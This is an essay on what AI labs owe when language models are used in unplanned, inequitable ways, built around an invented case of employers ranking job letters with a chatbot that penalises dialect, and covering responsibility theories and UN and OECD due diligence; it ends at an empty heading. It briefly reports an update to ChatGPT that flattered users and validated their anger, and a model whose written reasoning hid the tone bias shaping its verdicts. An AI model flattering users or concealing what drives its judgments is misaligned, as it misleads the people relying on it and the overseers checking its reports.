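# What AI labs owe when their systems are used in unforeseen and unequal ways

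## What counts as an unanticipated inequitable use

AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that develop AI models and supply them to others. Their main products are language models, which produce text in reply to written instructions (prompts). People use them to draft letters, summarise documents, write software and get advice. Because one model can do so many kinds of work, people regularly use it in ways the lab did not plan, and some of those uses harm certain groups more than others. This raises the questions of who is responsible for the harm and what a lab must do after release to notice it, learn from it and repair it.

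An unanticipated use is one the lab had not planned for at release, whether or not it could have foreseen it. An inequitable use is one whose harms fall more heavily on some groups, by design or in effect. Either can occur without the other. Spammers may use a system in ways the lab had not planned for without harming some groups more than others. If a lab sells a screening tool that favours men, the use is inequitable but planned.

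### The parties, and why no list of uses is complete

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's website, calls the lab a provider, whether it charges for its model or gives it away. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or builds it into a product. The user is whoever types the prompt: an employee of the deployer, a customer, or a private person at home, whom the Act does not count as a deployer.

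Many of the people affected by a system never use it themselves. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) gives the example of an academic whom students rate on the website Rate My Professors. Such a person has no account or contract with the company that runs the system, and may not know the system exists.

For most products, the supplier states an intended purpose and can, with care, anticipate the likely misuses. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, which makes its uses harder to foresee. Part of the difficulty is technical. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) found that developers can predict that a larger model will do better overall, but not its specific capabilities, inputs and outputs. The rest is social, because users can give a chatbot any instruction and so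 keep inventing uses for as long as it is available.

A lab can categorize how people have already used its systems. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) sorted real prompts into 24 task categories, including "edit or critique provided text". But that category could include both a student's essay and a job applicant's letter, and only the letter puts someone's livelihood at stake. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that because fairness depends on context, a lab cannot certify a model as fair before it knows where people will use it.

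### Three ways the harm arises

Sometimes an institution repurposes a tool to make decisions about people. Boyarskaya and her co-authors mention sentiment classifiers, programs that sort text by the feeling it expresses. Developers built them to assess product reviews, and others later used them to predict suicidal intent. A clinic that acted on such predictions might judge some groups of patients much less accurately than others.

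Users sometimes turn a tool against a group. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes two years of supplying GPT-3, an early language model. The company's staff had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but the misuse they encountered included "roleplaying of racist fantasies".

Ordinary use can also work worse for some groups. Zhou and her colleagues studied what happens when people write to a model in imperfect English. They took real Chinese prompts for writing tasks, had a model translate each into English at several levels of fluency, and gave 5,000 of these translations to 34 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download and run). Less fluent prompts got worse answers overall. The models reproduced weak organisation and thin vocabulary, though not spelling mistakes. For each one-point rise in an aspect of the prompt's fluency,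 on a four-point scale, the quality of the answer rose by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The effect per step is modest, but a writer who is weak in several respects would lose more. The exact figures deserve some caution, because the prompts were machine-made imitations of learners' English and the answers were graded by another model, which agreed only moderately with human graders.

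These differences affect who can notice the unfairness. Racist role-play is visible in the text, so a lab can search for it. A poor answer to a hesitant writer looks like any other poor answer, and the writer can't compare it with what a fluent writer would have received. When an institution repurposes a tool to judge people, they usually see neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last two situations, the unfairness appears only when someone compares many cases.

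### What the lab knew

Some harms are impossible to foresee. Boyarskaya and her co-authors cite a dilemma that David Collingridge, a writer on technology policy, described in 1982. While a technology is young and easy to change, nobody can tell what change it needs, and by the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive. They also warn that hindsight makes unpredictable harms look predictable. This warning protects labs from unfair blame, but it also makes their claims that a harm was unforeseeable hard to check, and labs have an obvious interest in making such claims.

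The lab could have foreseen other harms but did not. Boyarskaya and her co-authors call this a failure of imagination, a phrase they take from Arthur C. Clarke. They read 35 papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that had begun to require statements about social impact. Many authors overlooked disadvantaged groups, or treated misuse as a problem for later engineers and users. The sample was small and academic, and developers have since become more alert. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), bias made up over 44 per cent of the risks that developers listed, while discrimination and toxicity made up 27 per cent of the harms recorded in the news. Developers do think about discrimination in general, then, but they can easily miss the particular use that will lead to it.

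*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) reported that 30.9 per cent of the cases it analysed in a public database of AI incidents involved irresponsible or unintended use, or overreliance. A lab can therefore be nearly certain that some people will use its model for things it was never meant to do, without being able to say which things. It seems too harsh to blame the lab for every such use, and too lenient to excuse it from looking for them. A fair middle course is to count a use as unanticipated if a modest search before release would not have turned it up.

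Finally, a lab may foresee a harm and discount it. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some expert testers had felt that an update to ChatGPT was slightly off, and that it launched the update anyway because trial users liked it. The update flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, though OpenAI did not say that any one group suffered more. Discounting a warning is not always wrong, because labs receive more warnings than they can act on. But a lab that recorded its reasons for judging a risk small is in a better position than one that never examined it. A lab may also foresee a harm only in part. OpenAI said in 2022 that it had anticipated some kinds of misuse of GPT-3 but not how common they would be.

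A use stops being unanticipated once someone has reported it, because the lab then knows, or should know, about it. This applies to models already on the market as well as to the next one. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview, for instance, lists apps that generate sexual images of people without their consent among the practices that the EU bans from December 2026. A lab that releases an image generator now cannot call that use unanticipated. Often, though, people report a use before anyone has measured its harm. The lab then knows where to look, and the longer it fails to look, the harder its ignorance of the harm is to excuse.

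### The employers' shortlist

An invented example brings these distinctions together. Several thousand small employers without personnel departments receive more job applications than they can read. Each pastes the applicants' letters into a general chatbot and asks for a ranking. Applicants who write non-standard English rank lower than equally able applicants who write standard English, and the employers interview only those near the top. Nobody involved means to discriminate, and the lab that made the chatbot never sold a hiring tool.

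The example is invented, but several experiments make it plausible. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 2,019 pairs of tweets. Each pair expressed the same message in African-American English and in standard American English, and the models rated both versions on twelve traits, such as intelligence and politeness. They rated the African-American English versions less favorably on nearly every trait. Most of the gaps were small to moderate when the models saw one tweet at a time, but they generally widened when the models saw both together, as they would in a ranking. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect grew by about half. However, tweets are very different from job letters, and the widening was less consistent in other versions of Llama, Meta's open-weight model.

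In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash score interview transcripts from 100 Indian and 100 UK job seekers. The Indian transcripts scored lower even after the researchers removed names and places, so an employer probably could not solve the problem by blanking out names. Swapping one Indian name for another, to suggest a different gender, caste or region, made no significant difference. Part of the gap may reflect differences in experience, because the Indian speakers were all students aged 18 to 23 and half of the UK group were 30 or older.

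Chen and Xiao (2026) avoided that difficulty in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* by changing a résumé's presentation but not its evidence of competence. Llama-3.1-8B was the best of the set-ups they tried at picking stronger candidates, but it still reversed 29.6 per cent of its choices between pairs of candidates. Another small model, Mistral-7B, reversed 41.4 per cent. These reversals show instability, which need not hurt any one group. None of the three experiments used the strongest chatbots of late 2026, so the size of the penalty in current products is uncertain.

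The employers probably wouldn't notice the inequity from the chatbot's explanations. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a test in which Google's model Gemma 3 27B slightly favoured loan applications in formal language over the same applications in casual language, but tone came up in only 2.4 per cent of its written reasoning. The employers can also worsen the inequity without knowing it. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that when the wording of a job advertisement changed from inclusive to subtly exclusionary, six models acting as recruiters gave lower scores to candidates of every racial group, with large drops for non-White candidates.

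A rejected applicant also can't count on a different result elsewhere. If thousands of employers consult the same model, or models with similar faults, they reject the same people each time. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) concludes that correlated biases across models exclude members of some groups from hiring altogether more often than members of others. A single manager prejudiced against a dialect does less damage, because the next manager may not share the prejudice.

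The lab's best defence is that it never offered the chatbot for hiring. That defence may be weaker than it sounds, because many suppliers of general-purpose AI name recruitment in their marketing, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) observed. By December 2026, the use is well known (the European Commission lists CV-sorting software as high-risk), and researchers have published evidence of the harm. A lab that has still not looked into it can no longer claim that it had no warning.

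### What the lab might owe, and what it can control

Three duties are at issue. Monitoring means collecting and studying information about how people use the model after release. Learning means using that information to improve tests, policies and models. Remedying means putting right harm already done, by correction, apology, compensation or reversing a decision. The AI Act's definition of post-market monitoring, as the European Commission gives it, combines the first two. Providers collect and review experience of a system's use to identify any need for corrective or preventive action. The definition does not mention making amends to people the system has already harmed.

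For the employers' shortlist, monitoring would mean finding out that people paste in applicants' letters, and learning would mean testing whether dialect changes the ranking and then reducing the effect. Remedy is much harder because the applicants are not the lab's customers, the jobs have gone to others, and only the employers know whom they turned away.

How much of this a lab can do depends on how it supplies the model. A hosted model runs on computers that the lab controls, so the lab receives every prompt. Within the limits of privacy law and its own promises, it can study those prompts, block some of them, close accounts and change the model for everyone at once. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that it had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, and added that its lessons applied mainly to models supplied in this way. In 2025, OpenAI took about 24 hours to fully reverse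 its flattering update. But a hosting lab sees only part of what happens. It can see the ranking but not the interviews that follow. If the employer uses another company's product built on the model, the lab may not know that the model is being used for hiring. Raman and colleagues want labs to disclose which organisations they supply, partly because labs and deployers can otherwise blame each other while nobody fixes the fault.

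With an open-weight model, the lab gives up most of this control. Once an employer, or more likely a software firm that serves employers, has downloaded the files, the lab cannot see the prompts or stop the use. EU law distinguishes between withdrawing a system, which keeps it from reaching new customers, and recalling it, which takes it out of service for existing users. A lab can take down its download page, but it has no practical way to disable copies that people already have. It can test the model before release, publish warnings and offer a corrected version, though users don't have to adopt it. Sometimes another company runs the model for its customers, and that company can see who is using it and shut off their access.

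Open files let outside researchers run the model as often as they like and try to fix it. Kondapally and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B to give both versions of a tweet the same scores, and found that the gaps between scores shrank for some traits and grew for others. A lab that cannot see who uses its model can act on results like these in its next release.

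## Arguments about who is responsible when others change the use

In the employers' example, the lab built the chatbot, but the employers decided to rank job applicants with it. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how far a lab's lack of control over its users excuses it from responsibility for the resulting harm, and about whether a company can owe anything for a harm that is not its fault.

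### Control and knowledge

People usually blame someone for a harm only if that person had some control over it and could have known it might happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists both conditions and a third, freedom to choose, which is seldom in doubt when a company releases a product.

An unplanned use weakens both conditions. The lab loses some control because someone else picks the purpose. The lab shapes how the chatbot ranks letters, but the employer decides to use the ranking to choose who gets an interview. The lab may also lack knowledge, because it can't weigh the consequences of a use it hasn't thought of.

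With an ordinary machine, the user takes on the responsibility that the maker gives up. Matthias explains in *The responsibility gap* that the user learns from the operating manual what the machine will do, and so takes over control of it. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down their house with a candle that isn't defective is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A general chatbot has no such manual, so an employer chooses what to use it for without being able to predict, for example, how it will treat forty letters in different kinds of English.

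The employers therefore have an excuse too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes US judges who relied on software's risk scores in sentencing and parole decisions without fully understanding how the software calculated them, partly because the method was proprietary. The employers probably understand the chatbot no better. If we apply the two conditions strictly, the lab and the employers each have a partial excuse, and a rejected applicant may find nobody to hold responsible.

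### Many hands

When many people contribute to a harm, they have more excuses for it. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it.

The standard example in computing is the Therac-25, a radiation machine for cancer patients. Over two years in the 1980s, it gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, poor testing, a badly designed interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports among the causes. Any one of these alone might not have killed anyone.

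In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) argues against the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If it excused one person, it would equally excuse every possible replacement, and nobody would be responsible for something that people plainly did. A lab therefore cannot clear itself by pointing out that the employers would otherwise have used a rival's chatbot.

He also recommends describing the outcome precisely. In a large oil spill, particular people skipped a particular safety check, even though no single person caused all the damage. Likewise, somebody at the lab decided whether to test for dialect bias before release, although nobody there kept dialect speakers off thousands of shortlists.

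Thompson accepts that even after such an exercise, the damage can exceed what the individuals deserve blame for. He proposes appointing people in advance to watch for structural faults and to correct them or recommend changes. If they fail, everyone will know whom to blame. These overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because the people who know an organisation best usually depend on it. A lab's own monitoring team would have this difficulty.

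The employers' shortlist also involves many people outside the lab. Each employer turns away a few people and cannot see the wider pattern. Nobody manages the employers as a group, so nobody can appoint an overseer for them. But the lab's choices affect every ranking. That makes the lab the obvious place to look for the fault, though this alone does not make it the most blameworthy party.

### The responsibility gap

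In 2004, Matthias was worried about machines that learn. A traditional programmer writes every instruction, so any error is the programmer's, and someone can find and fix it. A neural network, the kind of program behind language models, stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read directly. Its makers can only test it and watch what it does. If it keeps learning while in use, its surroundings shape it further.

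One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive, who misses an important meeting. The operator did not choose this behaviour and the manufacturer could not have predicted it, so Matthias concludes that blaming either would be unjust. He argues that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a gap in which nobody is responsible.

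The argument is less persuasive for the employers' shortlist. A lab that trains a model, tests it and then releases a fixed version has more control than the maker of a lift that keeps changing. More importantly, Matthias is concerned with single events. He sets statistical predictions aside in a footnote, because knowing that most lifts run well does not tell anyone when one will fail. But an inequitable use is a statistical pattern. The lab needs to know whether letters in one woman's dialect score lower on average, and it can test for that without foreseeing what the chatbot will do with her letter.

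Matthias also allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising their dangers. A later reply, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

### The case for the user

Many software developers think that responsibility for a harmful use belongs with whoever chose it. *When AI Moves Downstream*, by Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, discusses other researchers' interviews with developers of open-source deepfake software, which makes realistic fake video. Some of the developers called the software merely a tool and left the ethics of each use to the user. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar argument at a US Senate hearing in 2025, saying the company wanted to give adults a lot of freedom and "trust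 them to be responsible with the tool". *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, by Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), quotes the remark to criticise it.

The position is appealing. Users know their own circumstances, and a lab held responsible for every use would have to watch its customers closely and forbid a great deal. People also don't usually hold makers of simple tools responsible for what others do with them. *On the Responsibility for Uses of Downstream Software* (Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky, 2019) gives the example of a company that sells painting supplies, which deserves neither praise if a customer paints a sign that says "Welcome Home" nor blame if a customer paints a racist one.

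The comparison with paint fails at an important point. Paint makes a racist sign no easier to paint than a friendly one, but a chatbot that marks down a dialect adds its own bias to the result, which the employer did not ask for and may not want. Wolf and colleagues would hold even a paint manufacturer partly responsible if one of its spray paints turned out to be especially good for large-scale graffiti and it did nothing to discourage that use.

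A separate argument for blaming the user is that the user's act can break the causal chain between the lab's work and the harm. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that a later act can do this if it is free, deliberate and informed, and if the person means to exploit the situation. Someone who uses a chatbot to write racist abuse fits this description well. The employers do not, because although they freely chose to rank the letters, they neither knew about the penalty for dialect nor meant to exploit it. The argument is therefore weakest for harms that the user cannot see. Even deliberate wrongs can be exceptions, since a decorator who leaves a client's front door open may share the blame with the burglar.

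Maitra and colleagues have a political objection to blaming users. They complain that warnings such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" leave users to do the checking. Drawing on studies of the climate debate, they argue that because the public has limited attention, stories about individual fault crowd out proposals for structural change. That may be a good reason for campaigners to concentrate on companies, but it does not show that the employers are innocent. Maitra and colleagues themselves agree that courts rightly punished lawyers who cited false information from AI. An employer who rejects applicants on a chatbot's advice, without reading their letters, seems open to a similar charge.

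### When ignorance is a fault

Ignorance excuses people only if they are not to blame for it. Thompson rejects the excuse when an official arranged not to know something in order to deny it later, or neglected to find out. An executive can also be responsible without having foreseen the exact mistake, if mistakes of that kind were likely. For example, an executive who rewards a drilling crew for speed should expect it to take risks with safety, even without knowing which precaution it will skip.

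The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum reached a similar view about computing in 1995. Wolf and colleagues explain that she started from a strict notion of responsibility, which requires that a person both caused and intended the harm, and then relaxed both requirements. The person's action need only be one significant cause among several, and carelessness can take the place of intention. Wolf and colleagues add that ignorance of the consequences would otherwise be an easy excuse for careless work.

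The standard for carelessness changes as people gain experience with a technology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm (a program that copies itself) and lost control of it when it spread much faster than expected. Worms were new then, so it was unclear whether the programmer had been negligent, but nobody today could plausibly use their novelty as an excuse.

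A difficulty with this view is that no lab can check every possible use of a general-purpose model. Thompson responds by making the standard of care depend partly on how much is at stake for society. By that standard, a lab should check uses in hiring more carefully than requests for birthday poems, even if people ask for far more poems.

The lab had reason to expect dialect bias in the employers' shortlist before anyone tested chatbots on job letters. Raman and colleagues cite 2020 research finding that speech-recognition systems consistently performed worse for speakers of African-American English. A lab that knew of such results was at fault if it never tested its chatbot on dialect. Whether it is also to blame for the lost interviews depends on what testing would have achieved. If the lab could have reduced the penalty or warned employers, its neglect made a difference. If no remedy was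 available and employers would have ignored a warning, the lab behaved badly but may not have made the applicants any worse off.

### The Software Responsibility Attribution System

These arguments do not settle how far back responsibility should extend when one company builds another's software into its own work. Wolf and colleagues proposed a method for deciding this, which they later named the Software Responsibility Attribution System.

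They adapted it from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who begins with the harm and ignores intentions. An analyst lists everyone whose actions together caused the harm, even if each action was innocent alone, and passes responsibility backwards through this network. In Floridi's version, responsibility stops at whatever those people took as given, including the software they used. Wolf and colleagues call this the Fixed History model. It suits a compiler, a program that turns a programmer's instructions into a form a computer can run, because the compiler's makers have little to do with what the finished programs are for.

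In their alternative, the Chained History model, the software has its own network of makers, and responsibility can pass back to them. They apply the model to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew after users taught it to produce hate speech. Microsoft's developers had released a system that learned from strangers on the open internet without adequate controls, so the analysis should include the developers as well as the users.

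The analyst chooses between the models by weighing five features of the software. Grodzinsky and colleagues later assessed AI on the same features.

| Feature | Original rule | Applied to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the hardware | Closer favours Fixed History | Not relevant |
| Risk | More risk favours Chained History | Chained, because AI changes as it takes in new information |
| Sensitivity of data | More sensitive favours Chained History | Chained, because developers choose and clean the training data |
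| Control over, or knowledge of, future users | More control favours Fixed History | Chained, because developers rarely control who acquires the system |
| Purpose | General favours Fixed History, special favours Chained | Fixed, because the AI in question is general-purpose |

None of the features automatically outweighs the others, and they are not a checklist. Long supply chains are also likely to reduce the original makers' responsibility, for example when their program is built into a second program and the second into a third.

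The system's authors made some changes when they applied it to AI. They had treated sensitive data mainly as a matter of privacy, but now accepted that a huge collection of text can do harm even if no single item in it is sensitive, because it can carry the prejudices of the people who wrote it. They concluded that choosing training data is a sort of programming, for which developers should answer. They also borrowed the idea of vicarious responsibility from the philosopher Goetze. A developer may be accountable for what the software does, rather as parents are for their children, and feel ashamed of it without being directly to blame. But they refused to let developers of learning systems claim only this milder responsibility if those developers had not worked to anticipate and reduce the risks. They considered adding the software's licence as a further feature but decided against it, because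 the question of control over users already covered it.

For the employers' chatbot, most of the features point to Chained History. Hiring is a risky use, application letters are personal, and almost anyone can open an account. The chatbot's general purpose points the other way, but the original reasoning about general-purpose software applies poorly to it. Wolf and colleagues had in mind things like the software that runs a touch screen, which reveals almost nothing about the ethical dangers of the apps that use it. A language model's prejudice against a dialect can affect hiring, teaching and customer service alike, so its general purpose spreads the fault.

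A more basic limit of the method is that a verdict of Chained History means only that the makers are candidates for responsibility. It does not settle how much responsibility they bear or what they must do. Two careful analysts could also disagree, since the features have no fixed weights.

### Duties without blame

Someone who sees a person drowning may have a duty to help even if they did not push that person in. Several writers think companies can have such forward-looking duties, but they give different reasons for them.

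The Code of Ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, covers unintended harm. Wolf and Miller helped write both the attribution system and the 2018 version of the Code. Under section 1.2, those responsible for a harm must undo or reduce it as far as possible, even if they meant well and were doing their assigned job. Section 2.5 adds that when nobody can reliably predict a system's risks, professionals should reassess them often as people use it, or not deploy it. This comes close to requiring post-deployment monitoring of general-purpose models. However, the Code binds ACM members, not their employers, and it leaves open who counts as responsible when a customer chose the use.

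The political philosopher Iris Marion Young offered a broader basis for responsibility, which she called the social connection model. Her main example was the sweatshop. She argued that shoppers who buy cheap clothes help to keep an unjust system going, so they share a responsibility to work with others to change it. Blaming them would be misplaced, because they do not mistreat the workers themselves. How much each person should do depends on their power, how much they gain from the system, their interest in changing it, and their ability to organise with others.

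On this view, it hardly matters that prejudice against dialects is older than chatbots, or that the lab never intended to spread it. The lab takes part in a hiring system that treats some speakers unjustly, and it has far more power over the rankings than any employer. The breadth of Young's model is also a weakness. Young gave even the victims a share of the responsibility because they have the strongest interest in change, which may seem harsh to a rejected applicant. Thompson's practical worry about such views is that if everyone is responsible, probably nobody will act. International standards for companies distinguish more narrowly between causing a harm, contributing to it and being linked to it.

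Some writers base responsibility on profit. In Italy, four students used a Google service to post a video of themselves assaulting a disabled person. A court convicted three Google executives over the video, but an appeal court later acquitted them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics thought the conviction threatened free expression because Google could not realistically approve every upload, while others thought it immoral to exempt a company from answering for damage that its profitable business did to other people. Profit explains why a lab should bear some of the losses from a use that brings it subscriptions. But benefiting from a use cannot be enough to create that obligation, because the applicants who got the interviews benefited too, and they owe the others nothing.

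The remaining ground for responsibility is ability. Whoever can most effectively prevent or repair a harm should do so, as with the drowning swimmer. A lab that hosts the chatbot can change it for every employer at once, which makes it a strong candidate. Some people go further and compare such a lab to a fiduciary, someone with a legal duty to look after another's interests. But if ability alone creates duties, a lab can avoid them by never building the means to monitor its model. The principle therefore also needs the idea of culpable ignorance, that a lab can be at fault for failing to build those means.

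### Duties to gather information

Raman and colleagues try to turn shared responsibility into specific tasks. They specify what labs and deployers should find out and disclose, rather than prescribing fair results. They want this information to cover the model, the organisation that uses it, and society. For example, a gap in scores may matter little until a recruiter relies on the scores, and it matters even more if most recruiters do.

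They do not ask labs to remove all bias. A model that cannot produce racially discriminatory language might be useless for finding clauses in old American property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning or occupying homes. Labs should still correct flagrant problems, such as a dataset in which every depiction of a group is offensive.

Beyond that, labs have two main duties. One is to study how their decisions affect fairness later. Researchers do not yet understand well which biases survive from the first stage of training into a finished product, or how much fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) can reduce them. Labs control these stages and usually have the money to investigate them. A lab that cannot afford the research should disclose more, so that outsiders can do it.

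Labs could also disclose which deployers they supply and the fields in which those deployers use the model. When a product discriminates, investigators could then work out whether the fault came from the model, a later change or misuse. They could also see whether products built on the same model were rejecting the same people for jobs, schools and housing. A regulator or certification body could hold any commercially sensitive information.

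Deployers are closer to the people affected, so their duties concern the context of use. They should disclose which social groups use their systems, how much the systems adapt to each user, and what people use them for. Some of this information could endanger people, such as non-citizens, so Raman and colleagues would have organisations collect as little of it as possible and store it separately from other data. Deployers should also evaluate their systems before and after release, on both real and artificial cases, and let outsiders do the same. Each method misses some problems. For example, people can report an offensive answer, but they seldom report that a system has overlooked their group.

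One objection is that information alone repairs nothing. A lab could publish a careful study of dialect bias and leave the bias in place, and the applicants would still have no interviews. Raman and colleagues largely concede this. They write that disclosure is "no guarantee of accountability", that it may not stop harmful practices without context and some means of redress, and that it can even assist surveillance. But they argue that information sometimes changes behaviour directly, as when audits of predictive policing led to public outcry and authorities suspended or altered the systems. It also helps regulators and others see where to act. They want regulation to compel disclosure because market pressure is not enough, and they value incident reports most where a report obliges the deployer to fix the fault. They say that sharing duties with deployers is not meant to absolve labs.

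This is a reasonable defence of information as a first step, though it relies on someone else to take the next one. The employers' shortlist also shows a practical problem with the lighter duties that Raman and colleagues want for small deployers. Those duties make sense for a single employer, but if several thousand employers are too small to evaluate anything, nobody examines their combined effect. A list of business customers would not help much, because many of the employers may have opened ordinary accounts.

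This gap narrows when a lab deploys its own model. Under Raman and colleagues' definitions, a company that supplies a model and also runs a public chatbot on it is both provider and deployer, so it is responsible for studying how people actually use the model, which it might otherwise leave to its customers.

### Where the verdicts part

The accounts differ most on the early days of chatbots, before anyone had tested them on job applications. If responsibility strictly requires control and knowledge, the lab is excused. Matthias might excuse everyone. Thompson would blame the lab's managers if they should have expected this kind of fault, and earlier findings on speech recognition suggest that they should have. Young would set blame aside and ask the lab to help change the system. By late 2026 the evidence had been published, and only the view that holds the user wholly responsible does much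 to excuse a lab that has not tested for the problem.

Accounts of responsibility also differ on open-weight models. Once employers have downloaded the files, the lab can do little, so it owes less if responsibility depends on ability. Grodzinsky and colleagues argue instead that open-source developers' lack of control over users increases their responsibility. The two views are easier to reconcile if the lab answers for each decision according to the power it had at the time. It had full control over whether to release the files and what to test first. Because it could do little to correct mistakes after release, it should have tested more carefully than a lab that could still correct them.

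The accounts also differ on who should make amends to the applicants. Under an account based on blame, the responsibility falls first on the employers, who made the decisions and could have read the letters. Under the argument from profit, the lab should pay towards the cost. Under the argument from ability, the employers and the lab share the responsibility, because only an employer can reopen an application and only the lab can correct the ranking for everyone. An applicant who never learns that a chatbot ranked the letters cannot ask either of them for amends.

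## International standards for companies linked to harm

Under international standards, what a company owes for a harm depends on how closely it is involved. The main standard is the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. The Principles are not law, but they apply to every company, whatever its size and wherever it operates. Under them, a company must respect human rights even where national law does not require it to.

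These rights include those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which rules out distinctions based on race or language. A hiring penalty for African-American English would therefore very probably count as a harm under the Principles, even if nobody intended it.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, applied the same ideas to AI in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026). Due diligence is a company's continuing work to find, prevent, reduce and account for harms linked to its business.

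### Three degrees of involvement

A company causes a harm if its conduct alone is enough to produce it. The OECD gives the example of a company that trains a model on its users' private data and fails to stop the model from leaking it. A company contributes to a harm if its conduct plays a substantial part in it, either by combining with someone else's conduct to produce the harm or by making it easier or more tempting for someone else to do it.

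A company is directly linked to a harm if it did not contribute to it, but the harm is connected to its products or operations through another organisation it does business with. In the OECD's example, a company developing a system to detect skin cancer buys labelled images from a supplier. The supplier's workers review and label thousands of images, some graphic, and many report that the work has harmed their mental health.

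| Degree | The company's own conduct | Other organisations' conduct | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | Stop or prevent the harm | | Owed |
| Contributes | Stop or prevent its contribution | Use leverage to reduce the remaining harm | Owed |
| Directly linked | No contribution to stop | Use leverage, and try to gain more if it has too little | Not required, though the company may help |

Leverage is the ability to change the behaviour of whoever is doing the harm. A linked company with too little leverage should consider ending the relationship, after weighing whether doing so would hurt people. John Ruggie (2016), who drafted the Principles, wrote that ending the relationship must be an option, particularly when the abuse is severe and nothing improves within a reasonable time.

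The distinction between contributing to a harm and being linked to it matters most to the people harmed, because a company that is only linked owes them no remedy. Debevoise and Enodo (2017), a law firm and a human rights consultancy, add that a company that contributed owes remedy only to the extent of its contribution. Companies therefore have an interest in describing themselves as only linked, and each company makes the first assessment of its own involvement.

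The United Nations commentary on the Principles counts a company's omissions among its activities, so a lab can contribute to a harm by failing to test its model. Under the commentary, a company that caused or contributed to a harm must also help to put it right, even if it did not foresee the harm and may therefore be less to blame.

The idea of leverage also partly addresses a problem with the argument from ability, which is that a lab could escape its duties by staying powerless. Under the Principles, a company that lacks leverage should try to increase it, for example by training its customers or working with other companies. The OECD suggests writing expectations into contracts, and withholding updates, customer support or servers from customers who do harm. Most of these measures are useless against someone who has already downloaded an open-weight model. The OECD accepts that licences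 are hard to enforce in such cases, and advises companies to consider releasing a system gradually as evidence of its risks emerges.

### The B-Tech project

The UN human rights office's B-Tech project applies the Principles to technology companies. OHCHR B-Tech's *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020) deals with what happens after a product reaches its users. It recommends that companies examine and change their own practices, including how they design products, and press their business partners to behave responsibly.

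The UN B-Tech Project's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* (2023) announced three papers on AI that produces content such as text or images, and argued that the Principles could add considerable value to developing the underlying models responsibly. The Principles did not have to change to cover these models. A lab would assess who might suffer from its model, act on the findings, check the results and report on them, as a clothing company should do with its factories.

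There is some evidence that technology companies can work in this way. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech calls for rights-respecting governance of artificial intelligence* mentions a human rights assessment of a Google tool for recognising celebrities, and one that Microsoft commissioned for its business cloud and AI products. The Google example is a weak test for general-purpose models, though, because it is far easier to list the people a celebrity-recognition tool might harm than those a chatbot might harm.

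### The six steps

The OECD addresses its guidance to companies throughout the AI supply chain, from investors and data suppliers to the businesses that use finished systems. It sets out six steps:

1. The company adopts a policy on responsible conduct and puts senior managers in charge of it. It also sets up a system for monitoring incidents.
2. It looks for harms, works out its own involvement in each and decides which to tackle first. Besides its own records, it consults affected people, court cases and public databases of incidents.
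3. It stops whatever it is doing to cause or contribute to harm, and uses its leverage over others. A lab might filter outputs, forbid certain uses, turn away risky customers or suspend the system.
4. It checks whether these measures worked and whether it had overlooked any risks.
5. It publishes what it found and did, with due regard for trade secrets. People affected by a harm it caused or contributed to should hear from it in a form they can understand.
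6. It provides remedy, or cooperates with others who do, when it has caused or contributed to a harm.

Although the steps are numbered, a company should carry them all out at once and keep repeating them. For a lab, this means that testing before release is not enough. The OECD recommends updating a model on the basis of monitoring, giving affected people a way to report problems, and supporting outside researchers who study the model in use.

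The OECD also calls due diligence "not a standard of perfection, but a standard of improvement". This standard is realistic, since no lab can prevent every harm. But it makes failure hard to prove, because a company can nearly always point to something it has improved.

### Ranking harms across thousands of customers

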